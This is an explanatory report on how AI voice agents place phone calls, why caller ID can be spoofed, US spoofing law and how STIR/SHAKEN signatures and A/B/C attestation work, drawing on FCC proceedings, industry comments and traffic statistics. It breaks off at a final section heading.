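# Caller Identity, Authentication and the Law for AI Voice Agents on the Telephone

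## How does a voice agent make a phone call, and why can caller ID be false?

An AI voice agent is software that holds telephone conversations. It recognises the other person's speech, generates a reply with a language model (the kind of AI system that runs chatbots) and speaks the reply in a synthetic voice. Businesses use these agents to book appointments, take orders and answer support calls. An agent's operator is the business or person it places or answers calls for. A voice-AI platform is the company that supplies the software, usually with a connection to a telephone provider.

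When a voice agent calls someone, the phone shows caller ID, which is a calling number and sometimes a name. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, noted in 2011 that people decide whether and how to answer based on who appears to be calling. A caller can display a number other than the one the call comes from. This is called spoofing, and some of it is lawful. The FCC writes the rules under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts autodialled calls and calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. Such calls are commonly called robocalls, whether or not they are legal.

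### One call from a dental clinic

Suppose a dental clinic wants to remind a patient about a check-up. The clinic, which is the operator, has an account with a voice-AI platform. The platform has an account with an internet telephone provider, and the patient has a mobile phone on a large network.

The platform's server starts the call by sending a request over the internet. OpenAI, whose speech model GPT-Live can hold phone conversations, publishes a guide to placing such calls. The request in the guide contains instructions for the agent (the sample reads "Help the user schedule an appointment"), the number to dial, the telephone provider's address, a username and password for that provider, and the caller's number, which the developer types in. The username and password identify the account placing the call, but nothing in the request shows that the account holder has any right to the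 caller's number, so any check has to come from the telephone provider.

The provider dials, and the platform's server receives one notice when the phone rings and another when the call connects. A connected call may have reached voicemail, so in *Build an Outbound Telephony Agent*, a guide from the speech-technology company Deepgram, the server holds the incoming audio for roughly two to four seconds while the telephone provider, Twilio, determines whether a person or a machine answered. The system leaves a synthetic message on voicemail and hangs up, but if a person answered, it passes the stored audio to the agent and the conversation starts. This delay may account for some of the silence people hear after saying hello.

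### What happens in each turn of speech

The patient asks to move the appointment to Friday afternoon. In the common design, which engineers call a cascade, three programs process that request in order. According to Deepgram's *Architecture Overview*, speech-to-text converts the audio into a transcript and detects when the patient has finished speaking, a language model generates the reply, and text-to-speech reads it aloud. If the patient interrupts, the agent stops talking and the loop starts again.

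The language model has no direct access to the clinic's diary, so the developer gives it tools, which are functions it can call in the middle of a turn. In *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, a tutorial from Salesforce's research group, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a hospital receptionist with five tools, for checking availability, booking, cancelling, looking up patients and looking up doctors. For the Friday request, the model would output a call to the availability function, the software would run it and return the free slots, and the model would put them into a sentence.

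People are used to quick replies, but all this takes time. Qiu and colleagues estimate that the three stages take about 1.6 seconds when run one after another: 400 milliseconds to transcribe, 800 to write the reply and 400 to voice it. Overlapping them cuts the wait to about 0.9 seconds, because the synthetic voice can begin the first sentence while the model is still writing the second. They also report a measured time of 755 milliseconds, the sum of 296 for the model to start, 143 to complete a sentence and 316 to synthesise it. This excludes speech recognition and the 700 milliseconds of silence that their system waits for before treating the speaker as finished.

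Delays measured from the listener's end are much longer. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) tested three agents that negotiated freight rates. They played the same 47 recordings of one speaker to each agent, over 77 calls per agent, and timed the gap between the end of the speaker's line and the start of a real answer. The median gap was 2.4 seconds for the fastest agent and 3.1 for the slowest. A tool call added about a second. They note that the most common gap in human conversation is under 0.2 seconds. They ran the tests without a telephone network, which would presumably have added more delay.

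The error counts from Popoca Moran and colleagues matter more for a clinic. The two cascades got about 5 to 6% of all words wrong but about 13% of spoken amounts. The study did not test dates or appointment times, which are also short phrases that one wrong word can make useless. The cascades also handled brief acknowledgements badly. When the simulated trucker said "ok" while the agent was still speaking, the agent registered a completed deal in 3 of 15 calls on one cascade and 2 of 15 on the other. These numbers are small, and both systems ran on default settings, but a patient who mumbles "ok" while such an agent is listing free slots could end up with an unintended booking.

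The third agent in that test, GPT-Live, made no such false deals and got only 2.9% of amounts wrong. It uses a newer design, in which one model takes in and produces sound. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) gives two reasons for the shift: fewer stages mean less delay, and transcription loses information carried in the audio. In March 2026, Qiu and colleagues wrote that every production voice agent was still a cascade. By September, Twilio's *How to Build a Voice AI Agent with OpenAI's GPT-Live* (2026) was showing developers how to use the newer kind on real phone calls.

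The telephone network cannot tell these two designs apart, or tell either from a human caller. An explainer from the communications company Bird describes the agent's connection as "indistinguishable from a softphone", an ordinary calling app on a computer.

### How the call reaches the patient

Internet calls are set up with the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), a text format for call requests whose present form dates from Rosenberg's *SIP* (2002). Simba Voice's *SIP Trunking 101 for Voice Agent Builders* lists the steps. The caller's side sends an INVITE message. The other side replies "Ringing" and then, when someone answers, "OK". The caller's side acknowledges, and the audio flows separately until one party sends BYE. The INVITE carries the calling number in a line headed "From".

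Several companies usually handle that INVITE. The clinic's internet telephone provider is the originating provider because it puts the call onto the public network. If it has no direct link to the patient's mobile network, it hands the call to an intermediate provider, which may hand it to another. The patient's mobile network is the terminating provider. If the call had started abroad, the first US company to receive it would be the gateway provider. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are more than 7,300 US providers and that each typically picks the next one by price, reliability or company policy. Two reminder calls to the same patient may well take different routes.

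According to Adei and colleagues, each provider typically ends the incoming call at its own equipment and starts a new one onward, rather than simply forwarding the INVITE, so that it can apply its own routing and billing. Some links along the way are older digital circuits that do not use the internet and are controlled by a separate protocol called Signalling System No. 7 (SS7). A provider that moves a call onto one of these circuits has to translate the INVITE into SS7 terms. The translation keeps the calling number but often loses extra information attached to the INVITE, including the digital signatures that US providers now use to vouch for the number.

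The platform's place in this chain is less clear. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice of proposed rules from May, quotes a comment from Numeracle about a case very close to the clinic's, in which a firm sells office software to medical practices and adds automated appointment reminders. Numeracle wrote that such a firm "probably does not consider itself to be a voice service provider", and it was unclear whether the firm is one in law. This matters because providers, not their customers, have the duty to sign calls. The FCC proposed to define origination as the technical act of placing a call onto the network with one's own facilities, and to create a new category, the initiating provider, for companies that resell telephone service to end users without facilities of their own. Under that wording, a voice-AI platform that buys calling in bulk and resells it to clinics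 looks like an initiating provider, while one that leaves the clinic to open its own telephone account looks more like a software supplier.

The same notice also describes confusion among wholesale companies that put resellers' calls onto the network. Some apparently believe that they are only intermediate providers, and so vouch for less than they should.

### Why the calling number is whatever the sender enters

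Peterson (2018), who wrote a later internet standard on the subject, calls the "From" line in an INVITE "user-populated". The caller's equipment fills it in, and the recipient cannot verify it without some cryptographic check. The clinic's platform enters the clinic's number, but a fraudster with an account at a careless provider can enter the same number just as easily.

SS7 has a similar weakness. The message that sets up a call carries the calling number in an optional field, and the exchange where the call begins can put any number there for each call (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, *Toward Standardization of Authenticated Caller ID Transmission*, 2017). Nothing protects the field on the way, so a company along the route could change it too. Older signalling does include a marker for how far to trust the number, with four values that include "User-provided, not screened" and "Network provided"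 (reference sheet in SmartCom Lab's *IEs*), but a handset ordinarily shows only the digits.

For decades, the ability to set a false caller ID did little harm because few people had it. *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014) describes the old network as a limited number of carriers that trusted one another, were easy to identify and faced real legal penalties for misbehaviour. Setting one's own caller ID meant running a telephone exchange or owning an office switchboard, which Tu and colleagues call prohibitively expensive for individuals and small businesses. Internet telephone companies then began to sell access to anyone with an internet connection, and some let customers choose their caller ID as a feature. The ITU (2022), the United Nations' telecommunications agency, observes that SS7 rested on the assumption that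 anyone connected to it deserved trust.

Incoming calls raise the same problem. OpenAI's guide tells developers to treat the caller details on these calls as "untrusted caller metadata, not authorization". If the clinic's agent also answers the phone, it should not read out a patient's appointments just because the call shows that patient's number.

### When spoofing is lawful

A ban on displaying any number other than the call's real source would prohibit many legitimate calls. Peterson and colleagues describe doctors who ring patients from their own mobiles but want the office number to appear, so that patients do not call back on a private line. Call centres similarly show the number of the company that hired them. The dental clinic's agent may call over an outgoing-only line while the patient sees the front desk's number. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011), summarising the FCC's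 first rules on spoofing, confirms that a company may show its main number in place of an individual's direct line.

Whether false caller ID is illegal in the US therefore depends on intent. The *Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009* made it unlawful to cause a caller ID service to knowingly transmit misleading or inaccurate information "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". The original ban covered only people within the United States. In 2018, Congress extended it to text messages and to callers abroad who contact people in the country, according to amendment notes published by CounselStack. The FCC's *Truth in Caller ID Rules* (2019) implemented the change.

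Two calls from other lines can therefore both show the patient the clinic's front-desk number, one legally and the other illegally. In the legal call, the clinic's agent confirms an appointment for Thursday at ten. In the illegal one, a scammer asks for a card number "to hold the slot". Tu and colleagues describe a similar scam in banking, in which the call shows a card issuer's number and plays a recording that imitates the issuer's phone menu and asks customers to "reactivate" their cards. Some unlawful spoofers impersonate no one in particular. Peterson and colleagues distinguish impersonation from anonymisation, in which the caller does not care whose number appears and may switch numbers at random to make the calls harder to block and trace.

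A provider handling either of the clinic calls can see the number and the destination but not the caller's intent. A prosecutor can try to prove intent afterwards, but the intent test gives the network very little basis for filtering calls. Peterson and colleagues were also doubtful about deterrence, since people who spoof to steal are already committing other crimes.

### Three separate questions about a call

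Someone who asks whether a call is "real" may want to know whether the number is genuine, who is behind the call, or whether the call is legal.

Here, a caller ID number is genuine if the caller has the right to show it. For example, a clinic's front-desk number is genuine even when the clinic calls from another line. STIR/SHAKEN, the signature system that US providers use, addresses whether the caller has that right.

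A genuine number does not prove who is calling, because a swindler can rent a number and display it truthfully. The FCC acknowledged this in an October 2025 notice on showing callers' names, which said that authentication can show people that a number is faked but "often does not let them know who is calling". Peterson and colleagues had warned in 2014 that robocallers would keep switching identities if numbers stayed cheap and nobody verified who was requesting them. The FCC was still working on the supply of numbers in November 2026, when it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* adds that internet telephone providers that have or seek such access will need new national-security certifications.

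Whether a call is permitted does not depend on whether it shows the caller's own number or gives the caller's real name. A clinic's call that does both may still break the TCPA if the patient never agreed to hear from an artificial voice. A dentist who personally calls the same patient from a mobile phone, but displays the front-desk number, is spoofing legally.

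## What does a STIR/SHAKEN signature prove?

A valid STIR/SHAKEN signature proves which telephone provider signed a call. It also proves that nobody has since altered the signed record, which holds the calling number, the called number, the time and a grade of A, B or C. The grade, called the attestation level, is the provider's own statement of how much it knows about its customer and the customer's right to use the number. The signature doesn't prove that the grade is correct, because a provider that awards the wrong one, by mistake or on purpose, still produces a valid signature.

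The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, designed the protocols through its STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) working group. SHAKEN (Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs) is a specification for how telephone companies should apply them. The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), a standards organisation, wrote it with the SIP Forum. FCC rules require US providers to use STIR/SHAKEN wherever their networks run on internet technology, unless an exemption applies.

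### How one provider signs a call and another checks it

Suppose the dental clinic's agent calls the patient at 10 a.m. New York time on 1 December 2026. When the INVITE reaches the originating provider, the provider's software picks an attestation level and fills in a short record called a PASSporT. The table shows the PASSporT for this call. Its layout follows a sample in a July draft from the IETF (2026), and the values are made up.

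| Field | Value in the clinic's call | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| alg | ES256 | The signature algorithm |
| typ, ppt | passport, shaken | The type of token |
| x5u | A web address | Where to find the signing provider's certificate |
| attest | A | The attestation level |
| dest | 12025550162 | The number the agent is calling |
| iat | 1796137200 | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
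| orig | 12025550147 | The calling number |
| origid | A 36-character code | The provider's own reference for the source of the call |

The software joins these fields into one piece of text and reduces it to a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single digit of either phone number would produce a different fingerprint. The software then combines the fingerprint with the provider's private key, a number only the provider should hold, to produce the signature. It puts the text and the signature in a line of the INVITE headed "Identity". They travel with the call as long as every link on the way uses internet technology.

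The patient's mobile network downloads the certificate from the address in the token. The certificate identifies the signing provider and contains its public key, which pairs with the private key. The network checks that an approved authority issued the certificate, recomputes the fingerprint from the text it received, and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the fingerprint. It also compares the numbers and time in the token with those of the incoming call. This catches someone who copies a genuine token from the clinic's call and attaches it to a scam call, because the copied token would contain the wrong called number, an old time or both.

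Any company that handles the call can read both numbers and the grade, but it cannot change them and keep the signature valid unless it has the private key. *RFC 8588* (Wendt and Barnes, 2019) defines a PASSporT as a JSON Web Token, a standard text format that software can sign without hiding the contents. The FCC's May 2026 notice describes the originating provider as "encrypting" the call details, which wrongly suggests that they are secret.

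The "origid" field helps people trace calls. Wendt and Barnes require it to be a unique code, which a provider can assign to a customer, a group of customers or a piece of equipment. Other companies can then see that two calls share a source without learning who the source is. The FCC has asked whether providers should put a standard company identifier in the field instead.

The clinic's reminder can still be blocked or labeled as spam after it passes the check. Networks feed the grade into software that makes that decision. The FCC has asked whether it should forbid networks from blocking A-level calls or labeling them as spam, but it has not decided.

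### Who can get a certificate

The patient's network can't rely on a public key unless it knows whose it is, so someone has to vouch for the providers, and the telecommunications industry does this itself. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), which the industry set up in 2019 under ATIS, makes the policies, and a company called iconectiv applies them as Policy Administrator. According to *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026), STI-GA's board has 12 volunteer representatives from cable, wireless, rural and internet telephone companies, among others, with seats for AT&T, Comcast and Google. The certificates come from certification authorities, of which the FCC counted 11 in April 2026.

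A provider that wants to sign calls needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC and an Operating Company Number from an industry association. It also needs a listing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, with a certification that it has implemented STIR/SHAKEN or follows the FCC's requirements for a programme against illegal robocalls. The Policy Administrator then issues a Service Provider Code token. The provider shows the token to a certification authority to get a certificate, and shows it again when the certificate expires. STI-GA allows certificates to last up to three years, but reports that most authorities limit them to one year and that some typically issue them for as little as seven days.

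These steps establish that a provider has completed the required paperwork. The FCC objects that none of them evaluates whether the provider is a legitimate business. STI-GA replies that this vetting should happen earlier, at the FCC's own database, where the agency accepts every filing and removes bad actors afterwards. Both criticisms seem fair, so a certificate is weak evidence that a provider is honest. The certification authorities cannot make up for this, because they never see the calls their customers sign or the grades those customers assign.

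The FCC lets a provider hire another company to run the signing software if the provider makes every attestation decision itself and the contractor signs with the provider's certificate. If contractors could sign with their own certificates, the signature on a clinic's call would identify the software supplier, and the patient's phone company would have to find out another way which provider had accepted the clinic as a customer.

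### What A, B and C mean

The grades come from an ATIS standard, whose criteria the FCC sets out in its notice. A provider may give an A, or full attestation, only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is responsible for the origination of the call onto the internet-based telephone network.
- It has a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify the customer.
- It has established a verified association between the customer and the calling number.

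A provider gives a B, or partial, attestation when it originates the call and can identify the customer but has not verified the customer's link to the number. It gives a C, or gateway, attestation when it has no relationship with the call's originator, such as when it brings in a call from abroad. In both cases the signing provider does not know enough to rule out a false number, though the number may be genuine.

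The ATIS standard also permits a C, the lowest grade, whenever a provider cannot meet the criteria for an A or a B. But STI-GA's guidance, which the FCC quotes, gives a C from an originating provider as an example of an improper attestation. An originating provider that cannot identify its customer therefore has no clearly correct grade to give, and arguably should not be carrying the call.

In ATIS usage, a "customer" is whoever buys service from the provider, which can be a reseller. A provider may therefore give a call an A attestation based on what it knows about a voice-AI platform, without knowing anything about the clinic that uses the platform.

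The standard is loosest on what counts as a "verified association". It leaves the test to each provider's policy and warns that the provider's reputation may depend on how rigorous that policy is. In the best-known failure, the FCC found in 2024 that Lingo Telecom had given A-level attestations to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that carried an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's general certification that it had a verified association with the numbers it used. The patient's network in the clinic example could not have caught such a mistake by checking the signature, because a call with the wrong attestation level still has a valid signature.

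### The clinic's call with three different grades

In the simplest arrangement, the clinic opens an account with the internet telephone provider that its platform uses and rents a number there. The provider originates the call, knows the clinic, and has a record of assigning it the number, so the call should get an A attestation.

If the platform holds the account and passes the number on to the clinic, the provider may never have heard of the clinic. The provider can still justify an A attestation under present practice, because the FCC expects an originating provider to grade a reseller's calls on what it knows about the reseller. Here, the provider knows the platform and assigned it the number. With that A, the provider vouches for the platform's right to the number, but the patient's network cannot tell whether the provider is vouching for the platform or the clinic.

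The clinic would probably prefer to show its front-desk number, which patients recognise. Suppose a local telephone company assigned that number. The agent's provider can identify its customer but has no record linking that customer to the number. According to an ATIS technical report that the FCC quotes, such a call would normally get a B attestation.

The clinic can earn an A by proving that the number is its own. One way is to get a delegate certificate from the local telephone company that assigned the number and present it to the agent's provider. In 2024, the FCC declined to require providers to accept these certificates, and it is now gathering evidence on whether to do so. The Voice on the Net Coalition (2026), a trade group for internet calling companies, reports that the certificates are not yet widely adopted and that in some cases nobody offers them. The ATIS standard mentions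 other routes, including a business agreement or evidence that the customer has access to the number. After Lingo, the FCC wants to rule out agreements that contain only a general promise, but it has asked whether an agreement that lists the specific numbers should be enough.

In a third arrangement, the platform uses a foreign telephone provider, which hands the call to a gateway provider in the United States. If the call shows the clinic's US number and arrives without a signature, the gateway provider must sign it before passing it on over an internet link. The correct grade is C because the gateway provider did not originate the call and has no relationship with the clinic. From this signature, the patient's network can identify only the company that brought the call into the country. The Voice on the Net Coalition says that an industry group has tested a scheme for carrying signatures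 across borders and is rolling it out. The FCC has asked whether such a scheme's safeguards are strong enough to keep illegal foreign calls from arriving with valid authentication.

The C depends on the call's route, not on where the speaker is. An agent running on a server abroad can get an A if the clinic has an account with a US provider that originates the call. Scammers take advantage of this too. The American Bankers Association and other groups told the FCC that most illegal calls originate inside the United States, typically through telephone companies that the callers have set up there. Once someone answers, a second internet call connects them to a scammer overseas.

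A dishonest caller can also get a higher grade than an honest one. A clinic that lawfully shows its front-desk number when calling over another provider's line gets a B, while a swindler who rents a number under a plausible business name can get an A, even from a provider that follows every criterion.

### What even a correct A leaves unproved

A correctly awarded A means the signing provider can identify its direct customer, but the token in the table has no field for the customer's name, so the patient's network does not receive it. Delivering verified names requires an addition to the system. In October 2025, the FCC proposed that networks should not show people that a call received an A unless they also show verified information about who is calling.

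The provider signs the call while setting it up, before the patient's phone rings, so the signature cannot depend on anything said on the call. The token also doesn't record why the clinic is calling or whether the patient consented. If the dentist personally made the same call through the same account, the token could be identical except for the time.

An illegal call can therefore be correctly graded A. The FCC's current proposals rely partly on a figure from the company Numeracle that 48% of illegal calls carry an A, which the FCC treats as evidence of improper grading. But some of those calls presumably came from numbers that the callers had properly rented, so the grade was right and the calls were illegal for some other reason. Stricter grading would not stop those calls.

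### The FCC's plan to police the grades

In its May 2026 notice, the FCC proposed to write the three attestation levels and their criteria into federal rules. Providers already have to follow the ATIS standard, but the FCC wants less room for interpretation and a firmer basis for penalties. Under the draft, a provider could claim to know its customer only if it had met the FCC's requirements for vetting customers and upstream providers. A provider that assigned the number to the customer would be presumed to have a verified association. A general promise from the customer would not establish one. Nor could a provider claim an association with a number that should never place calls, such as an unallocated one.

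The draft also forbids providers from wilfully grading calls too high or too low. ZipDX, a telecommunications company, gave the FCC evidence that providers may give calls low grades to avoid scrutiny. A provider that gives a C instead of an A avoids claiming to know its customer and can more easily present itself as a middleman. The FCC would also ban providers from selling better grades or threatening customers with worse ones, although it asked for evidence that anyone does this.

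The proposed base penalty for a wrong attestation is $1,000 per call. At that rate, the base penalty for Lingo's 3,978 calls would have been almost $4 million.

The FCC's notice is inconsistent about why providers get the grades wrong. In one paragraph, the FCC says the primary cause is a lack of specificity about what the criteria allow, but in the next it says the main driver is the presence of bad actors. The cause matters because clearer criteria should help confused providers but would do little to change the behaviour of dishonest ones, except by making them easier to penalise.

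In the biggest change for voice-AI platforms, the FCC wants the company that serves the end user directly to decide the grade, even if it has no network equipment of its own. The originating provider would then have to sign the call with that grade. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that this would impose new duties on resellers and contact-centre platforms. A voice-AI platform that resells calling would probably have to decide whether each clinic has a right to the number its agent displays.

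This would base the decision on better information, since the platform knows the clinic and the wholesale provider often does not. But the FCC itself raises the concern that an originating provider might then have to sign an A without knowing whether the clinic has a right to the number. The ATIS standard currently allows only the provider responsible for origination to give an A or a B, so the FCC has asked whether it would need to modify the criteria.

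The Voice on the Net Coalition supports putting the attestation levels into the rules, but it also wants companies that serve end users to be able to get their own certificates and sign their own calls. It argues that these companies assign the numbers, monitor calling patterns and have commercial reasons to prevent fraud. It adds that some already sign, which lets the terminating provider see who they are, and that this information would be lost if only originating providers could sign. The argument about visibility is strong, because in the clinic's case a platform's certificate would give the patient's network more information than a wholesaler's would. The argument about commercial incentives is weaker, because a platform also earns money from the customers whose calls it would have to give lower attestation levels.

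STI-GA has a narrower objection to the wording. The FCC's discussion defines an improper attestation as one that fails to conform to the ATIS standard "and the Commission's rules". STI-GA argues that carriers should not have to interpret the entire body of FCC rules each time a customer makes a call. The objection is overstated, because the FCC's draft rule refers only to a single section on caller ID authentication. It is still partly valid, because that section brings in the vetting requirements.

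A larger dispute concerns STI-GA's role. The FCC wants it to vet providers before they receive a token, refuse those that seem unlikely to comply, investigate suspected misuse and report on its enforcement every quarter. STI-GA objects that its board consists of telephone companies, which could face antitrust claims for judging and perhaps excluding their competitors. It also disputes that Congress gave the FCC authority over it.

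The FCC and STI-GA also disagree about STI-GA's record of revoking tokens. According to the FCC, STI-GA told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative, except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. STI-GA calls this inaccurate and describes eight investigations that state attorneys general brought to it. It says it permanently revoked one provider's token and suspended a second provider, whose token it permanently revoked after the FCC had acted against that provider. The other six providers fixed their signing. Even by STI-GA's account, providers that grade calls wrongly have rarely lost their ability to sign.

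These arguments reflect a disagreement about what the system is for. The FCC describes it as a way to deter spoofing, by letting providers verify that the displayed number matches the caller's. STI-GA says it is meant to identify the originating provider, so that investigators can trace illegal calls and act against those responsible. By STI-GA's measure, the signatures on Lingo's calls worked if they identified Lingo. They did not protect the people who answered those calls. For those people, the FCC's emphasis on accurate grades makes more sense, although the cryptography itself can guarantee tracing and not the accuracy of a grade.

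Forty-nine State Attorneys General (2026) support the FCC's effort to make attestations more trustworthy. They oppose turning its proposed rules for vetting upstream providers into voluntary best practices, as the Voice on the Net Coalition would prefer. Consumer Reports (2026) also wants the agency to close loopholes in STIR/SHAKEN. The attorneys general filed their comments on 8 September 2026, when the rules were still proposals. The FCC plans to give providers at least 12 months after it publishes any final rules, so the new grading requirements could not take effect before September 2027.

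## How often does caller ID authentication fail?

In August 2026, about 45% of the calls in one large monthly count had no signature when they reached the recipient's telephone company. Figures for wrong grades are less complete and come mostly from companies and trade groups that want the FCC to act on the problem.

Failure can mean a missing signature, which leaves the patient's network with nothing to check, or a wrong grade, which means a provider has vouched for more or less than it knows. It can also mean a fraudulent call whose signature and grade are both correct, such as one from a number the swindler has rented. A single failure rate would not be much use, because more signing would help only with missing signatures and stricter grading only with wrong grades.

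### How many calls arrive signed

The monthly count comes from TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and preventing robocalls. It pools data from hundreds of telephone companies that use its products, covering the calls they receive from other providers. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls were signed, the highest share since the series began in April 2021. The table compares that month's figures with a low point in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) and with the figures in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*.

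| Share of all calls received | September 2025 | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, any level | 38.0% | 44.4% | 54.8% |
| A | 25.7% | 30.1% | 33.8% |
| B | 3.2% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| C | 6.7% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

The three levels don't add up to the signed total. TransNexus does not explain the gap, which has grown from 2.7 percentage points in December to 7.3 in August. Over 40% of the apparent improvement since December therefore consists of signed calls with no reported level, which may or may not be useful to the receiving network.

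The trend is still better than the FCC suggested in May 2026, when it wrote that the problem "may be worsening". The FCC relied on TransNexus figures that showed the signed share of calls falling from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. That share has since risen above its October 2024 level.

TNS (2026), a company that analyses calls for telephone carriers, reports much more extreme numbers. In 2025, 85% of the traffic between seven of the largest US carriers was signed, and 93% of that signed traffic had an A. Only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller carriers was signed. Telecompetitor's *Top Tier Carriers Strengthening Robocall Mitigation with Signed Traffic Success* (2025) summarises an earlier TNS report, which found that the signed share between smaller carriers dropped by about 25% in 2024.

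The two companies' figures are compatible. TNS separates calls by the size of the carriers and covers a whole year, while TransNexus combines all the calls its customers receive in a month. The TransNexus total should therefore fall between the two TNS figures. Neither TNS group includes calls from a small provider to a large one. The clinic's reminder, which goes from an internet telephone provider to a big mobile network, may well be such a call.

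Both companies also profit from concern about the gap. TransNexus sells the signing software, and a month before publishing its report, TNS launched a service for moving carriers off older circuits. This is no reason to think the numbers are false. Neither sample is random, though, so a different set of customers could produce a different total.

The FCC must report to Congress every three years on how well caller ID authentication technology works. The first report, in 2022, found STIR/SHAKEN effective at authenticating caller ID information, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. Before writing the second, the agency asked whether it should also consider the effect on illegal spoofing or on all illegal robocalls, as Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025) reported. A system can authenticate caller ID information effectively and still do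 little to reduce spoofing or robocalls.

In its May 2026 notice, the FCC relied on a 2025 report's findings about the quality of signatures. The report acknowledged that providers give improper attestations and that these can lead blocking and labelling software to treat calls wrongly. Companies that commented on the review tended to worry more about missing signatures. In *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, TransNexus counted eight filings that blamed network links that don't use internet technology and five that complained of improper A grades.

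### Where the signatures go

Most explanations of authentication failures start with older circuits. A call loses its token if any link on its route is an older circuit, so one of two identical reminder calls could arrive signed and the other unsigned if they take different routes.

Nobody outside the industry has a full map of these routes, so Adei and colleagues simulated one. They started from the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, in which about 56% of 7,346 US providers had deployed STIR/SHAKEN in January 2025, and assumed that larger providers had adopted it first. In their model, 78% of calls crossed at least one link that could not carry a signature, well above the unsigned share in the TransNexus data. One reason may be that the model gives too little weight to direct connections between large carriers. Another is that a company further along the route can sign a call again.

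If a call arrives unsigned from the originating provider, FCC rules require the first intermediate provider to sign it before passing it on over an internet link, much as a gateway provider must for calls from abroad. The call then counts as signed, but its C-level attestation doesn't convey what the originating provider knew about the caller. In August 2026, only 39.5% of calls in the TransNexus data arrived with A- or B-level attestation, which only an originating provider may give.

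Some of the loss may be deliberate. TransNexus suspects that certain providers send calls over older circuits "to launder their identity", and the trade group ACA International told the FCC that scammers do this to avoid blocking. Neither claim is easy to test, because a provider may also choose these circuits to save money.

Other calls may never have had a signature. ZipDX told the FCC that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks, which follow suspicious calls back to their source. The FCC infers that the remaining 35% were unsigned and suspects that some providers are ignoring their duty to sign calls. Some of those calls could have started on older equipment, where the duty does not apply.

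### How often the grade is wrong

To show that an A is wrong, an investigator needs to know that the caller had no right to the number. This is clearest when the number is invalid, because nobody has a right to use it. TNS examined calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025 and told the FCC that certain top-tier carriers had given an A to around 8% of theirs. For other carriers the figure was 57%. All of those grades were wrong, and it is hard to see how a provider that checked its customers' numbers at all could have given an A to more than half of its calls from invalid numbers.

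The American Bankers Association and other groups examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had received an A or a B. The As were wrong, but the Bs may have been correct, because a B means the provider has not verified the customer's link to the number. The combined figure therefore overstates the errors by an unknown amount.

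TransNexus also tracks the ten providers whose signed traffic has the highest percentage of robocalls. According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026), 98.6% of these providers' calls had an A attestation. In August the share fell to 71%, and most of the rest had a C. According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), only 27.2% of the top ten's calls had an A and 71.8% had a B, but by December the A share was back up to 88.1%.

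The top ten may change from month to month, which could explain some of these swings. If the same providers were changing their grades, they are unlikely to have suddenly learned less about their customers in November and more in December. TransNexus sensibly concludes that networks should look at the signing company's record as well as the letter grade.

Authentication can also disadvantage honest callers. Convo runs a video relay service that lets deaf people make calls through sign-language interpreters. It told the FCC that its telephone provider planned to give its users' calls a C, and it feared that networks would block the calls or label them as spam. Another relay company, Hamilton Relay, said that different providers graded its calls differently because they read the rules differently.

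The attestation level still helps somewhat in predicting whether a call is a robocall. In TransNexus' August data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C, almost five times the rate for an A. But because A is by far the most common level, these rates imply that about 39% of the robocalls with a known level had an A, 16% a B and 45% a C. A network that trusted every call with an A would therefore let through a large minority of these robocalls.

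These percentages need careful interpretation because TransNexus does not say how it identifies robocalls or whether it separates legal from illegal ones. The clinic's reminder is legally a robocall. If the software recognises robocalls by their calling patterns, an agent that rings a few dozen patients a day might not be counted, while a large, lawful reminder service might be.

### Harmful calls with nothing wrong in the signature

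Fraudsters have been moving towards real numbers, which can correctly receive an A. When the FCC (2025) tightened its rules on phone numbers in December 2025, it said that bad actors had bypassed caller ID authentication by using the growing number of internet telephone providers with access to numbers. A statistic on wrong grades would not include these calls, because their grades are correct.

SIM boxes exploit the same weakness through mobile networks. A SIM box holds many SIM cards, the chips that identify a phone to its network, and places calls through them. These calls look to the carrier like mobile calls from its own subscribers. TNS reports that scammers use SIM boxes to start calls inside a carrier's trusted network, where the calls receive an A attestation.

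TNS describes these as invalid attestations, which is only partly convincing. The carrier assigned each number to the SIM card that is using it, so the number is probably genuine. It is less certain that the carrier can identify its customer, particularly if someone bought the cards in bulk under false names. Checking the signature at the receiving end won't reveal this. The originating carrier has to notice that one subscriber makes hundreds of calls a day from one place.

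A foreign call that the gateway provider signs with a C is a milder case. The signature is correct, but it doesn't help the person answering decide whether to trust the number, because a relative's call from abroad gets the same C as a scammer's.

### Sending the token around the old circuits

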